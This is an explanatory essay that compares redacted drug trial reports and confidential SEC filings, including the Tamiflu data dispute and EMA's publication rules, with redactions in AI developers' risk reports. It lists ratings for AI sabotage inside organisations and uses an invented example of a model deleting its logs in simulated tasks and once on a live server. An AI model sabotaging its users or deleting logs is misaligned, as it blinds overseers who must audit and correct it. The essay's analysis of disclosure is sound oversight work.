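# Redacted drug trial reports and confidential securities filings as precedents for AI risk disclosure

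## What gets redacted, and who reads the full document

Redacting a document means removing marked passages before publication while keeping a full copy. Regulators have allowed this for decades in documents that people use to make decisions about health and money, including drug trial reports and the business contracts of publicly traded companies. Developers of advanced AI now do this too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes reports containing its arguments about how much catastrophic risk those models pose, and it leaves some of the evidence out of the public version.

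Outside analysts, such as researchers, journalists, investors and critics, have only the redacted version and whatever else they can obtain. How far they can trust it depends a good deal on whether a regulator, court or reviewer other than the author has read the full document, and on what that reader is free to say.

### The documents and the decisions that rest on them

A clinical study report is the full account of a drug trial that a company submits to regulators, often running to thousands of pages. The company that sponsored the trial writes it or pays a contractor to do so. ECRIN's *ICH E3 guideline on Structure and Content of Clinical Study Reports*, an entry by a European clinical research network, describes a 1995 guideline that sets a common structure for these reports in Europe, Japan and the United States. *ICH E3 Structure and content of clinical study reports*, from the European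 Medicines Agency (EMA), the European Union's drug regulator, lists the guideline's topics, including study design, the statistical plan, sample size, and the evaluation of efficacy and safety. Outsiders who know this structure can notice when a report lacks something it should contain, such as a safety evaluation.

In the European Union, EMA's committee for human medicines assesses these reports and gives an opinion before the European Commission decides whether the company may sell the drug. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration does both jobs. Since October 2016, EMA has published many of the reports it receives, so outsiders can see them after regulators do. EMA's *Clinical data publication* lists allowing academics to re-assess the data as one of the aims.

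Companies whose shares trade in the United States must file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, and attach their important contracts, such as a licence to sell a drug or an agreement with a main supplier. Two businesses sign the contract, and the one that files it chooses which terms to redact, typically prices, royalty rates or volumes. Whether a term can be redacted depends largely on whether it is material, meaning important enough to change a reasonable investor's decision. Investors use what remains to decide whether to buy, hold or sell. SEC staff check that the filing follows the disclosure rules but do not judge whether the contract is a good one. Large investment managers periodically file a list of the shares they hold, and may ask to leave a position out for a while, for instance because they are still buying. The SEC calls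 permission to leave something out of a public filing "confidential treatment".

A frontier risk report is a document in which an AI developer argues how much catastrophic risk its most capable models pose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary safety framework, promises one every three to six months. Each is to cover the threats the company considered, the test results for each model, the safeguards and how well they work, and the company's reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the remaining risk. The first under the current version of the policy, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in February and runs to 104 pages. It rates four dangers:

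- Sabotage by AI models inside the organisations that use them: "very low but not negligible".
- AI that automates research and so speeds up technical progress dangerously: "very low".
- Help for individuals or small groups seeking known kinds of chemical or biological weapon: "very low but not negligible".
- Help for better-resourced groups seeking new kinds of such weapons: low, "but with substantial uncertainty".

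The August edition had grown to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

Anthropic's specialists draft the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, give final approval and decide on any further development or release. They then send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body set up by the company. The board and the Trust must approve it only when a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models impose much of the risk anyway. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

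METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR is an independent evaluator of AI systems, so its report is an outsider's assessment, made with the companies' participation. The developers' own reports are closer to what a drug company submits.

The three systems differ greatly in who makes the decision. A drug company cannot approve its own drug, and the officials who decide see the full report. Investors make their own decisions, but with less information than the company has. Under Anthropic's policy, Anthropic both writes the risk report and makes the decision, and the people who receive the public version have no say in it.

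### Who disclosure would hurt

Companies justify most redactions on one of three grounds: personal privacy, commercial harm or danger to the public.

Privacy redactions protect the patients in a trial and the professionals who ran it. Disclosure could reveal someone's illness to an employer or a neighbour. An analyst who wants to know whether a drug works seldom needs names, so these redactions are the easiest to accept. But a patient's age, hospital and dates of treatment may identify the patient, and an analyst may also need them to judge whether the drug caused a death. EMA publishes each company's account of how it anonymised the data and how much less useful the data became.

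The commercial ground for redaction protects the company and its shareholders. EMA defines commercially confidential information as non-public content whose release may undermine a company's legitimate economic interest. A rival that reads a royalty rate in a filed contract can immediately use it in its own negotiations. But the company that disclosure would hurt also writes the document and proposes the redactions. It has reason to hide bad trial results as well as manufacturing methods, because disclosing either would hurt sales. EMA's position is that clinical data cannot count as commercially confidential, with limited exceptions.

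Redactions for public safety protect people who have no connection to the document. For example, a risk report might describe a gap in the safeguards that stop a model from helping to make a weapon, and an attacker could read it. This kind of danger is usually called an information hazard, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines it as a risk arising from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

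Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. The idea of using fission to make a bomb, or a demonstration that a bomb is possible, may be enough for a capable team to develop one. An attention hazard can come from facts already in print, because pointing to one saves an adversary the work of searching. If the danger in a risk report lies in the exact prompts that defeated a safeguard, the developer can cut the prompts and publish a summary. But if the danger lies in the bare fact that a certain approach works, a summary reveals as much as the details would.

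Bostrom's concept also covers more than danger to the public. Its risks from adversaries include enemy hazards, where information strengthens someone who threatens us, and competitiveness hazards, where it strengthens a rival who may intend no harm. Loss of intellectual property is a type of competitiveness hazard, so an ordinary trade secret is an information hazard too. A developer that cites "information hazards" therefore has not said whether it is protecting its readers or itself. The typology is also not enough to decide whether a particular secret is worth keeping, because Bostrom catalogued the ways information can harm without assessing how common or serious the harms are or how they compare with the benefits of openness.

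Anthropic (2025) redacted text from its pilot risk report on two separate grounds: that it would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that it would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify doing so. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the redacted passages fell into these categories. The passages covered matters such as how the company filters training data and how its models differ between generations.

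The current policy gives a non-exhaustive list of four grounds for redaction: legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. Redactions for legal compliance mostly serve to prevent one of the other kinds of harm, since export controls and national security rules are meant to protect the public, and a confidentiality clause in a contract protects a business partner.

Some redactions can be defended on both commercial and safety grounds. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that the company described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Faster rivals would hurt Anthropic commercially, and they would also endanger the public if rapid AI progress is itself dangerous. Readers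 should tolerate more secrecy when it protects the public than when it protects a company's business, because society can reasonably ask a company to accept some commercial losses for openness but has much less reason to accept disclosures that help attackers.

### Four questions for every case

The same questions apply to a trial report, a contract and a risk report:

1. Who holds the full copy?
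2. Who decides what to remove?
3. Can an outsider tell that the author removed something, and why?
4. Can anyone test the claim later by other means?

European regulators receive the whole trial report long before the public version exists. The SEC used to receive full contracts in a similar way, because a company that wanted to keep terms secret had to submit an application and an unredacted copy. Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' briefings, reports that amended rules ended both requirements in April 2019 for terms that are immaterial and would cause competitive harm if disclosed. SEC staff can still ask for the full text, but the National Law Review reports that they return or destroy it after their review if the company has followed the procedure. The businesses that signed therefore probably hold the only lasting complete copies of many contracts.

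Anthropic promises to share each unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees, who can object if they think the public version hides too much. The policy automatically requires a full external review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions are so important that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess the conclusions. The company's executives, its board or the Trust judge whether the redactions are that important. In other cases, the company must arrange a review of all or part of the report if the Trust asks for one, and that review may stay private. METR has read the full pilot report, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on a private version of the August edition.

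The three systems differ more sharply in who decides what to redact. A drug company proposes its redactions to EMA and must justify any made on commercial grounds. The agency reviews them and makes recommendations, and the company submits a revised version. A company filing a contract applies the SEC's test itself and may hear from SEC staff afterwards. That test has changed since 2019, and Troutman's *SEC Eliminates "Competitive Harm" Requirement for Confidential Treatment of Material Contracts*, a law firm's note, explains that companies no longer have to show competitive harm. Anthropic decides on its own redactions and lets a reviewer comment. In the autumn of 2026 it also had the right to redact non-public information from METR's own publications, while METR kept the right to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing text.

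All three systems mark their redactions visibly. EMA's published reports cover personal data with a light blue box labelled "PPD" and commercial information with a black box labelled "CCI", so readers can see why each passage was removed. In a filed contract, "[***]" replaces the missing term, and the company must also note the omission in the filing's index of exhibits, according to Skadden's *A Guide to Redacting Commercially Sensitive Information From Exhibits* (2019). Anthropic commits to disclosing every cut in the public version and to trying to give a brief reason. One entry in the table of contents of its February report reads only "[Appendix redacted]", with a footnote giving public safety as the reason. The next appendix starts on the same page, so readers can't tell how long the missing one is. The neighbouring appendices cover protection levels and the security of the model's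 weights (the files that make up the trained model), so readers can guess at the missing appendix's subject but can't confirm it.

Bostrom's work suggests one reason for such terseness. An adversary who discovers that someone tried to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable and look harder, so a mark that helps an honest analyst can also help an attacker.

Even a well-marked cut can leave very different amounts to check. Take an invented sentence from a risk report: "In 400 simulated tasks the model deleted its logs 6 times, and it did so once on a live server." A developer might publish it in any of these forms:

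- "In 400 simulated tasks the model deleted its logs [redacted] times, and it did so once on a live server."
- "In [redacted] the model deleted its logs 6 times, and it did so once on a live server."
- "In 400 simulated tasks the model deleted its logs 6 times."

If only the number is redacted, an analyst with access to the model can build similar tasks and measure the rate. If the method is redacted, the analyst can't repeat the test or tell whether the 6 means 6 in 10 or 6 in a million. If the incident is cut without a mark, the sentence still looks complete, and a reader would naturally conclude that the behaviour had appeared only in simulation. A "[redacted]" at the end would at least prompt the reader to ask what was removed, but only someone with the full copy could tell whether it was a serious incident or the name of a software tool.

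Some of these gaps close over time. Other researchers can run a new trial of an approved drug, and doctors see how patients fare on it. Money paid or received under a secret contract eventually appears in the company's accounts, and under the SEC's older procedure, confidentiality also had to have an expiry date, as another briefing on Mondaq notes. Outsiders can similarly check claims about an AI model's abilities once the public can use the model, but they can't check a model that runs only inside the company.

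The overall claim of a risk report is harder to test than any of these, because a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that one was very unlikely. Even if the chance were 5% a year, 19 years in 20 would pass without one. An outside analyst has to examine instead the evaluation results, incident counts and descriptions of safeguards that the developer based its rating on, any of which can be redacted.

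## Tamiflu: independent reviewers obtain the full trial reports

Oseltamivir is an antiviral drug for influenza that the Swiss company Roche sells as Tamiflu. In the 2000s governments bought it in bulk in case of a pandemic, partly because they believed it would keep people out of hospital. A group of independent researchers tried to check that belief in 2009 but couldn't, because much of the evidence was in clinical study reports that only Roche and some regulators held. They spent four years getting those reports. After reading them, they concluded that the trials did not show that the drug kept people out of hospital. A team with access to patient data from many of the same trials then disputed that conclusion.

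### The claim behind the stockpiles

The United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of oseltamivir (Tamiflu) before the 2009 flu pandemic, according to *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012). Media reports put the British government's spending at over £500 million. The US Department of Health and Human Services said the drug would cut hospitalisations and save lives. The committee that advises the US on influenza policy and the Australian and European drug regulators expected it to reduce complications such as pneumonia.

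Doshi and colleagues traced most, and perhaps all, of these claims to a single 2003 paper. In it, Laurent Kaiser and colleagues, with Roche's support, pooled ten randomised trials that the company ran in the late 1990s. They reported that treatment reduced complications and hospital admissions.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) knew of the same trials when it approved Tamiflu in 1999, and it came to a different conclusion. It made Roche state on the label that the trials had not shown a reduction in complications, and in 2000 it cited the company for breaking the law by claiming otherwise. But the FDA never challenged the other US health agencies that kept saying the drug reduced complications.

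### Four years of requests

Cochrane is an international network of researchers that publishes systematic reviews, which assess all the trials on a medical question together. After the outbreak of H1N1 influenza in April 2009, Britain's National Institute for Health Research commissioned an update of Cochrane's review of oseltamivir and similar drugs. Doshi (2009), in *Neuraminidase inhibitors*, recalls that Tom Jefferson, who led the work, wrote to the team that he expected plenty of new data on side effects and none on effectiveness. Two days later, a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, sent Cochrane a comment pointing out that the existing review relied on Kaiser's paper for its claims about complications, and that most of Kaiser's ten trials had never appeared in a journal.

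The reviewers asked Roche for the data. In October 2009 the company declined, saying that another independent group was starting a similar analysis and already had access to the study reports. Roche also offered the reviewers a confidentiality agreement, which they refused to sign. It would have made all the data confidential and barred them from disclosing "the existence and terms of this Agreement". If they had signed, readers of their review would have seen the conclusions but not the data, and would not have known that Roche had set conditions.

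The reviewers published their account in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, in December 2009. In response, Roche promised to release "full study reports" for the ten trials "within the coming days". It then supplied about 3,200 pages, which contained only parts of the reports. The reviewers did not notice at first that anything was missing, and when they later asked for more, Roche cited their apparent satisfaction.

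Over the following year and a half, Roche gave a series of other reasons for not sending the rest:

- The release already went as far as patient confidentiality and intellectual property allowed.
- Some of the reviewers lacked independence, and they had copied journalists into their emails to the company.
- The reviewers already had all the data they required.
- Weighing a drug's benefits and risks was the job of regulators.

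The reviewers accepted that Roche's concern about patient confidentiality was valid, but saw no reason why the company could not anonymise the data. They also thought it reasonable for Roche to ask for their analysis plan, and they sent it in December 2010 after publishing it. Roche still did not send the full reports.

Meanwhile, the reviewers had also turned to EMA, which announced in November 2010 that it would make such documents public and later adopted a formal policy of publishing them. A freedom of information request produced tens of thousands of pages in 2011. EMA had redacted them only lightly, and Doshi and colleagues found nothing commercially sensitive in them.

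EMA's copies were also incomplete. The agency had never received the full reports for at least 15 trials, apparently because it had not asked for them, and it declined to request the missing appendices on the reviewers' behalf. In January 2012 Roche said it had made full data "available" to health authorities around the world, which could be true even if some of those authorities had never looked at the data.

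Roche finally released the remaining reports in 2013. Heneghan, Jefferson and Doshi then put about 150,000 pages online, so that anyone who disagreed with their findings could repeat the analysis. They noted that neither the World Health Organization nor the American and European disease control centres had reviewed these reports.

### What a journal article leaves out

A clinical study report begins with a synopsis of about five pages, similar in length and detail to a journal article on the same trial. The table gives the median lengths of some later parts across 78 reports on 14 drugs, including oseltamivir.

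| Part of the report | Median length | What an outsider can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Trial protocol | 62 pages | Whether the investigators measured what they had planned to measure |
| Statistical analysis plan | 15 pages | Whether they analysed the results as planned |
| Attached tables | 337 pages | Whether the totals in the text are right |
| Effectiveness results for each patient | 447 pages | Whether the totals match the individual cases |
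| Harms for each patient | about 110 pages | Which patients had which problems, and when |

Investigators write the protocol before they enrol any patients, and they record later changes as amendments. An outsider who has both can see whether a company promoted a favourable result it had not set out to test, or dropped an unfavourable one. A journal article may omit the protocol and describe the methods only as its authors chose to present them afterwards. In one oseltamivir trial, the protocol and its amendments contained 26,761 words, while the corresponding text in the journal article contained 1,177.

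Germany's institute for health technology assessment compared clinical study reports with journal articles and trial registry entries across 16 of its drug assessments. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* reports that the study reports gave complete information on 90% of the items the institute needed about methods and outcomes, compared with 46% for journal articles and 51% for registry entries. *Benefits and harms of Risperidone and Paliperidone for treatment of patients* reports that, for these two schizophrenia drugs, 80% of study reports, 33% of journal articles and 3% of registry entries explained allocation concealment, which stops staff from knowing which treatment the next patient will get. Without it, staff can steer healthier patients towards the drug.

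In the Tamiflu reports, the reviewers found serious adverse events in trials whose published papers had reported none. They also learned how many trials there had been, what the placebos contained, and why investigators had recorded some cases of pneumonia as complications of flu and others as side effects. A case recorded as a side effect does not count against the drug's effectiveness.

Even these reports were often incomplete. The reviewers could read the original protocol for only 40 of the 78 reports and the individual patient listings for only 29. Those listings were database printouts, which are much harder to analyse than the original data files.

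### What the full reports changed

In April 2014 Cochrane published the new review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014). The reviewers used 107 clinical study reports and regulators' comments instead of journal articles. After judging whether each trial's design was suitable, they analysed 46 trials, all placebo-controlled and sponsored by the manufacturers. Twenty tested oseltamivir in 9,623 people, and 26 tested zanamivir, a similar drug sold as Relenza, in 14,628.

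Adults who took oseltamivir for flu-like illness began to feel better 16.8 hours sooner on average, after 6.3 days instead of 7. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, was 8.4 to 25.1 hours. Otherwise healthy children began to feel better 29 hours sooner, but the reviewers detected no benefit in children with asthma. The drug caused nausea in about one in 28 adults treated and vomiting in one in 22.

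The reviewers found no significant effect on hospital admissions. In the *BMJ* version of the review, the risk of admission with oseltamivir was 0.92 times the risk with placebo (confidence interval 0.57 to 1.50). The trials were therefore compatible with anything from a 43% reduction in admissions to a 50% increase.

Patients on oseltamivir reported fewer cases of pneumonia, about one fewer for every 100 people treated, but the difference was not significant in the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form. No trial defined pneumonia, and no oseltamivir treatment trial reported cases confirmed by X-ray. Jefferson and colleagues concluded that the trials could not settle whether the drug reduces complications.

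So the claim about hospital admissions was no longer supported, and the claim about complications was unresolved. The reviewers also found no good evidence that oseltamivir stops people from passing on the virus, although the World Health Organization had planned to contain a new pandemic by giving the drug to whole populations. They discovered that the FDA had already rejected the claim that it prevents transmission, too. They added headaches and possible psychiatric and kidney problems to the known harms of taking the drug for prevention. They also found weaknesses in the trials. In 11 oseltamivir studies, the placebo looked different from the drug, so some patients or doctors may have guessed who was getting which.

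The full reports did support other claims. Oseltamivir shortened symptoms and, when taken as a precaution, prevented one person in 33 from falling ill with flu.

Independent statisticians assessed the review in *Tamiflu and Relenza for treatment and prevention of influenza*, published by the Science Media Centre, a British press office. They considered its main claims broadly justified and its sources a major strength, but had reservations about its tone. The reviewers called the benefit small, which is a value judgement, but did not describe the harms as small, though arguably they were. The increase in psychiatric problems among people treated for flu was not statistically significant, and the evidence for it came mainly from patients on a larger dose than usual. The statisticians also warned that a lack of good evidence for a benefit does not show that there is none. Complications were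 too rare in these trials to give a clear answer, and most participants had been healthy before they caught flu, so the review provided little evidence about more vulnerable patients.

Others attacked the campaign around the review. Social Science Space's *Tamiflu and the Ethics of the British Medical Journal* (2014) blamed the uproar over wasted money on competition between medical journals and on credulous reporters. Even if that is true, it doesn't affect the trial results. Jack (2014), in *Tamiflu*, argued more usefully that the story looks like simple company greed only in hindsight, and that it could easily have ended as a commercial and public health disaster. A government facing a possible pandemic may reasonably buy a drug that has only a modest chance of saving lives. But it needs to know what that chance is, and the agencies that recommended oseltamivir had mostly presented the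 benefit as established.

### The same trials, counted differently

Roche rejected the review's conclusions and provided money and data for another analysis, *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults* (Dobson, Whitley and colleagues, 2015), which appeared in the *Lancet*. The analysis pooled individual records for 4,328 adult patients from nine Roche trials, whereas the Cochrane reviewers had worked from the totals in the study reports. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the nine trials were the same adult treatment trials that Cochrane had used, plus one more.

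| | Jefferson and colleagues | Dobson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom relief, all patients | 16.8 hours sooner (mean) | 17.8 hours sooner (median) |
| Extra patients with nausea | 3.7 in 100 | 3.7 in 100 |
| Extra patients with vomiting | 4.6 in 100 | 4.7 in 100 |
| Hospital admissions | No significant effect among all patients | 0.6% with the drug and 1.7% with placebo, among patients with confirmed flu |

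The two teams agreed closely on symptoms and side effects. They disagreed about hospital admissions and complications largely because they counted different people. The Cochrane team counted everyone assigned to a treatment. Dobson and colleagues counted only patients with laboratory-confirmed influenza, and in that group they also found fewer chest infections that needed antibiotics, 4.9% on Tamiflu against 8.7% on placebo.

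There is a good argument for leaving out people without flu. If the drug works by attacking the flu virus, it can't help someone with a different infection, and including such people makes its effect look smaller. The symptom results fit this, since patients with confirmed flu recovered 25.2 hours sooner.

The argument against analysing only patients with confirmed flu is partly practical, because doctors often prescribe the drug before they know whether a patient has flu. Such an analysis could also be biased in favour of either the drug or the placebo. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable at the start of a trial, but laboratories confirmed some infections only afterwards, from a rise in antibodies. Jefferson and colleagues found that fewer patients on oseltamivir than on placebo had this rise. If the drug itself affects who tests positive, the infected patients in the two groups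 may no longer be comparable.

The problem is worse because there were few hospital admissions. At the rates in the table, 17 of every 1,000 infected patients on placebo would be admitted, compared with 6 of every 1,000 on the drug, so classifying a few cases differently could noticeably change the result. The figure for chest infections is less sensitive to this because it includes more cases. But it counts infections for which a doctor prescribed antibiotics, and doctors differ in how readily they do that.

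Roche funded the 2015 team through a foundation. CEBM (2015), a page from Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, reproduces the team's statement that neither the company nor the foundation had any role in the analysis or the decision to publish. Roche did supply the data and answer questions about it. Six of the Cochrane review's authors signed critical letters to the *Lancet* later that year, and the 2015 team replied.

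Even so, the two sides had similar views on what patients should be told. Arnold Monto, who co-wrote the 2015 analysis, said that whether Tamiflu's benefits outweigh the nausea and vomiting "needs careful consideration" (Healio, 2015). The Cochrane reviewers also asked doctors to weigh the benefits against the harms.

### New trials after 2015

Publicly funded researchers have since run their own trials of oseltamivir. One trial in primary care enrolled 3,266 adults and children with flu-like illness. Its lead investigator, Christopher Butler, told Medical Xpress (2019) that patients recovered about a day sooner with the drug, and older and sicker patients two to three days sooner. Nausea and vomiting were more common among those who took it. These results are consistent with both earlier analyses.

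The benefit did not depend on whether a test had confirmed influenza. That seems to support the Cochrane reviewers, who had argued that oseltamivir eases symptoms generally rather than by acting specifically on the flu virus. But patients in this trial knew whether they were getting the drug, and people who expect a medicine to work may report feeling better sooner, whatever is making them ill.

The case for stockpiling depended more on the drug's effect on severe illness, about which the early trials could show very little. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, a summary of the dispute, found no randomised trials that researchers could pool on severe outcomes. Observational studies, which compare patients whose doctors chose different treatments, consistently suggested that the drug reduced deaths among the severely ill. On that basis, the summary recommended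 the drug for hospital patients with confirmed flu and for pandemic stockpiles. But observational studies can mislead, because the patients who received the drug may have differed from the others in ways that affected their survival.

In 2026 a randomised trial gave the opposite result. REMAP-CAP, an international trial of treatments for severe lung infections, assigned 442 critically ill patients with influenza to five days of oseltamivir, ten days, or no antiviral drug. More patients died within 90 days in both oseltamivir groups, according to UMC Utrecht's *REMAP-CAP finds oseltamivir ineffective in critically ill patients with influenza*. The investigators stopped this part of the trial early because the results had crossed a preset limit. Australian intensive care units were advised to pause the drug for critically ill patients before the results were public, according to Monash University's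 *REMAP-CAP Oseltamivir Results Explainer*.

Researchers running another large trial, RECOVERY, decided to continue. Its data monitoring committee, whose members can see results that the investigators can't, considered REMAP-CAP's data together with RECOVERY's. The committee's chairman reported "no cogent reason" to change the trial (Sandercock, 2026, *RECOVERY trial DMC report in response to presentation of REMAP CAP oseltamivir*). According to an earlier letter from Sandercock (2026), a recent systematic review had randomised data from only 74 patients for estimating the drug's effect on deaths. The RECOVERY investigators wrote that the drug could have a major harm that had gone unnoticed through decades of use, but that this would be very surprising.

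REMAP-CAP's result counts against the assumption that a drug that helps mostly healthy people with ordinary flu a little must help the critically ill a lot. Reviewers could not have tested that assumption even with full access to Roche's old reports, because the early trials had not enrolled critically ill patients. The result cannot settle the argument of 2014 and 2015, which was about mostly healthy people with ordinary flu.

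### Why the reviewers could challenge the claim

Clinical study reports follow a standard structure, so the reviewers could tell that Roche's 3,200 pages lacked the trial protocols and the complete history of amendments. They could then ask for those parts by name, and Roche could not plausibly deny that they existed.

Two teams with opposing views and different forms of the data arrived at almost identical figures for hours of illness and cases of vomiting, because everyone understands those measures in much the same way. The trials had never defined pneumonia, however. Publishing the full reports could not supply the missing definition, and the dispute about complications continued after all the reports were public.

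Finally, EMA also held copies of the reports. It released tens of thousands of pages to the reviewers while Roche was still refusing to send more, and these pages gave them evidence that the missing sections mattered. The reviewers could get them only because EMA had recently decided to release such documents. The FDA probably held more complete reports, along with data on individual patients, but it had historically treated such material as confidential or as a trade secret.

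## The European Medicines Agency's rules for publishing trial reports

The EMA kept clinical study reports secret until 2010, when it began releasing them on request after researchers complained that it would not hand over reports on two anti-obesity drugs. In 2016 it started publishing reports without waiting for a request. In the first year of publication, it refused about three-quarters of the redactions that companies proposed for commercial reasons. Redactions that protect patients' privacy now hinder outside analysts the most.

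### The complaint about two anti-obesity drugs

In June 2007, researchers at the Nordic Cochrane Centre in Denmark asked EMA for the study reports and protocols of trials of two obesity drugs, orlistat and rimonabant. They said that companies often reported trials in a biased way, and they wanted to analyse the evidence themselves. EMA refused, saying disclosure would harm the companies' commercial interests. The researchers complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies but cannot overrule them.

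EMA argued that competitors could use the reports to develop similar drugs and work out a company's long-term plans. It also said that redacting the documents would take too much work, since those for one drug filled about 500 volumes, and that the redacted versions would be worthless to the researchers. The researchers replied that trials in patients come at the end of a drug's development and would hardly help a rival design one. They had already obtained 56 study reports on a third anti-obesity drug from the Danish regulator. EMA also said the researchers had not shown that disclosure could save lives, and they admitted that they couldn't show this without the documents they were requesting, which contained the evidence.

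The Ombudsman's staff broke this deadlock by inspecting the files in October 2009. They looked at 15 trials and found no information on the drugs' composition or manufacture, and no marketing or development strategies. EMA's representative maintained that even the tables of contents were confidential.

Under EMA's own access rules, as the EU courts had interpreted similar ones, EMA could withhold a document on commercial grounds only if two tests were met. First, EMA had to show that disclosure would "specifically and actually" undermine a commercial interest, and that this risk was reasonably foreseeable rather than hypothetical. Second, the public interest in disclosure could not outweigh that commercial interest. The Ombudsman concluded that EMA had failed the first test, so he did not need to apply the second. He called for release in May 2010, and EMA agreed that August.

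By then the evidence was less useful, because in January 2009 the European Commission had withdrawn rimonabant's authorisation, and EMA had approved a low-dose form of orlistat for sale without prescription. The researchers had first asked for the trial reports before either decision.

### Release on request

EMA adopted Policy 0043, its policy on access to documents, on 30 November 2010. The Ombudsman had closed the case six days earlier, according to Mondaq's *Transparency of pre-clinical and clinical trial data in the EU*. Anyone can request documents without giving a reason, and Clinical Trials Arena notes that people can use the documents they receive without restriction. The Tamiflu reviewers benefited from the new policy a few months later.

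Release on request can be slow. The European Ombudsman's *Decision in case 1602/2016/JAS* describes a researcher who asked for 32 study reports in May 2014. EMA released them in batches of several hundred pages, and by September 2016 the researcher had received about 22,000 pages and was still waiting for the rest. EMA had the equivalent of 12.5 full-time staff handling 110 to 120 requests at a time. The number of requests had grown from fewer than 200 in 2011 to more than 800 in 2016. The Ombudsman considered about 900 pages a month reasonable in the circumstances.

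EMA also changed what it treated as confidential while it was processing the request. In early 2015 it redacted vaccine lot numbers, which identify the batch each dose came from. It later stopped treating them as commercial secrets, but by then it had blacked them out on most of the researcher's pages. The Ombudsman did not think EMA should have to redo the redactions, and suggested that the researcher make a new request for the pages that mattered.

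A vague standard makes this kind of inconsistency hard to avoid. In another case, the Ombudsman asked EMA to explain redactions that did not appear to cover anything confidential. According to BioPharm International's *EMA Responds to Questions about Confidential Information*, EMA held that EU law gives ample guidance on personal data but that commercial confidentiality has no agreed or binding definition.

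### What a company must show in court

In 2013 AbbVie sued to stop EMA from releasing trial reports on Humira, its arthritis drug, and InterMune sued over documents on Esbriet, a drug for scarring of the lungs. The president of the EU's General Court ordered EMA to hold the documents back while the cases continued. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set those orders aside in November 2013 and sent the matter back for a new decision. Both companies later dropped their cases before the courts had ruled on whether a company could keep a whole trial report secret.

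The Court of Justice answered that question in January 2020, in two appeals. PTC Therapeutics wanted to block the release of a trial report on Translarna, its drug for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and MSD Animal Health wanted to block the release of toxicology studies of Bravecto, a flea and tick treatment for dogs. EMA had already agreed to redact some passages in both cases. The companies argued that it should have presumed the entire documents confidential, and one of the court's advisers, Advocate General Gerard Hogan, had recommended such a presumption.

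The judges disagreed, holding that EMA was not obliged to apply a general presumption of confidentiality and was free to examine the reports passage by passage. A company that wants to keep a passage secret has to identify it and explain, before EMA decides, how releasing it would specifically and actually harm the company. As in the Ombudsman's decision ten years earlier, the harm has to be reasonably foreseeable. It isn't enough to say that the trial was expensive or that a rival might find the report useful.

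The companies did have reason to worry, because a rival could submit a released report to a regulator outside the EU in support of its own version of the drug. When EMA publishes reports on its own initiative, it requires readers to agree not to do this anywhere in the world, but it sets no such condition for documents it releases on request.

### How EMA publishes a report

EMA adopted Policy 0070, under which it publishes trial reports without waiting for a request, in October 2014. EMA's *Questions and answers on the European Medicines Agency policy on publication* lists commercial confidentiality, patient confidentiality and the meaning of "raw data" as the main concerns raised in a 2013 public consultation.

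*European Medicines Agency policy on publication of clinical data for medicinal products* (2019) is the current text. It covers applications that EMA received from January 2015 onwards, or from July 2015 for new uses of existing drugs. EMA publishes the reports even if regulators refuse the drug or the company withdraws its application, so outsiders can also study drugs that were not approved. It waits until the procedure is over to protect the decision from outside pressure, so analysts can use the published reports to challenge a decision only after it is made.

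For a new medicine, the process runs as follows, according to EMA's *Clinical Data Publication (CDP)* (2025) and Quigley (2023), in *Transparency*, a presentation by an EMA official:

1. EMA sends the company a list of the documents it expects to publish. The company has 14 days to agree or to argue that some of them fall outside the policy.
2. The company submits copies with its proposed redactions marked, at the latest 30 days after EMA's committee gives its opinion on the drug. It also submits a written justification for each commercial redaction and a report on how it anonymised the patients.
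3. EMA reviews the proposals, which takes up to 84 days, and sends back its conclusions.
4. The company makes the final version and declares that the reports are the same ones EMA assessed.
5. EMA publishes the final version within 120 days of the committee's opinion.

The declaration in the fourth step helps prevent partial releases like Roche's in the Tamiflu case. EMA can also check for missing documents, because it has the originals. In the first year, 19 of 54 final packages were unsuitable for publication when they first arrived. In some of these, pages were missing or the company had not carried out EMA's decisions on commercial redactions.

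The company uses a table to justify redacting text on commercial grounds. EMA's *Justification table template* (2025) has columns for the page, the section, the exact text and an explanation of how releasing it would damage the company's commercial interest or competitive position. EMA fills in the last two columns with its verdict (accepted, partially accepted or rejected) and its reason. The company must also tick a box to confirm that the information is not already public.

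EMA's *External guidance on the implementation of the European Medicines Agency policy* tells companies to mark individual words or figures rather than whole pages or tables. It sets out five reasons for refusal:

- The information is already public.
- It contains nothing innovative.
- Readers need it to understand the rest of the report, so disclosure is in the public interest.
- The company's justification is insufficient.
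- The justification is irrelevant.

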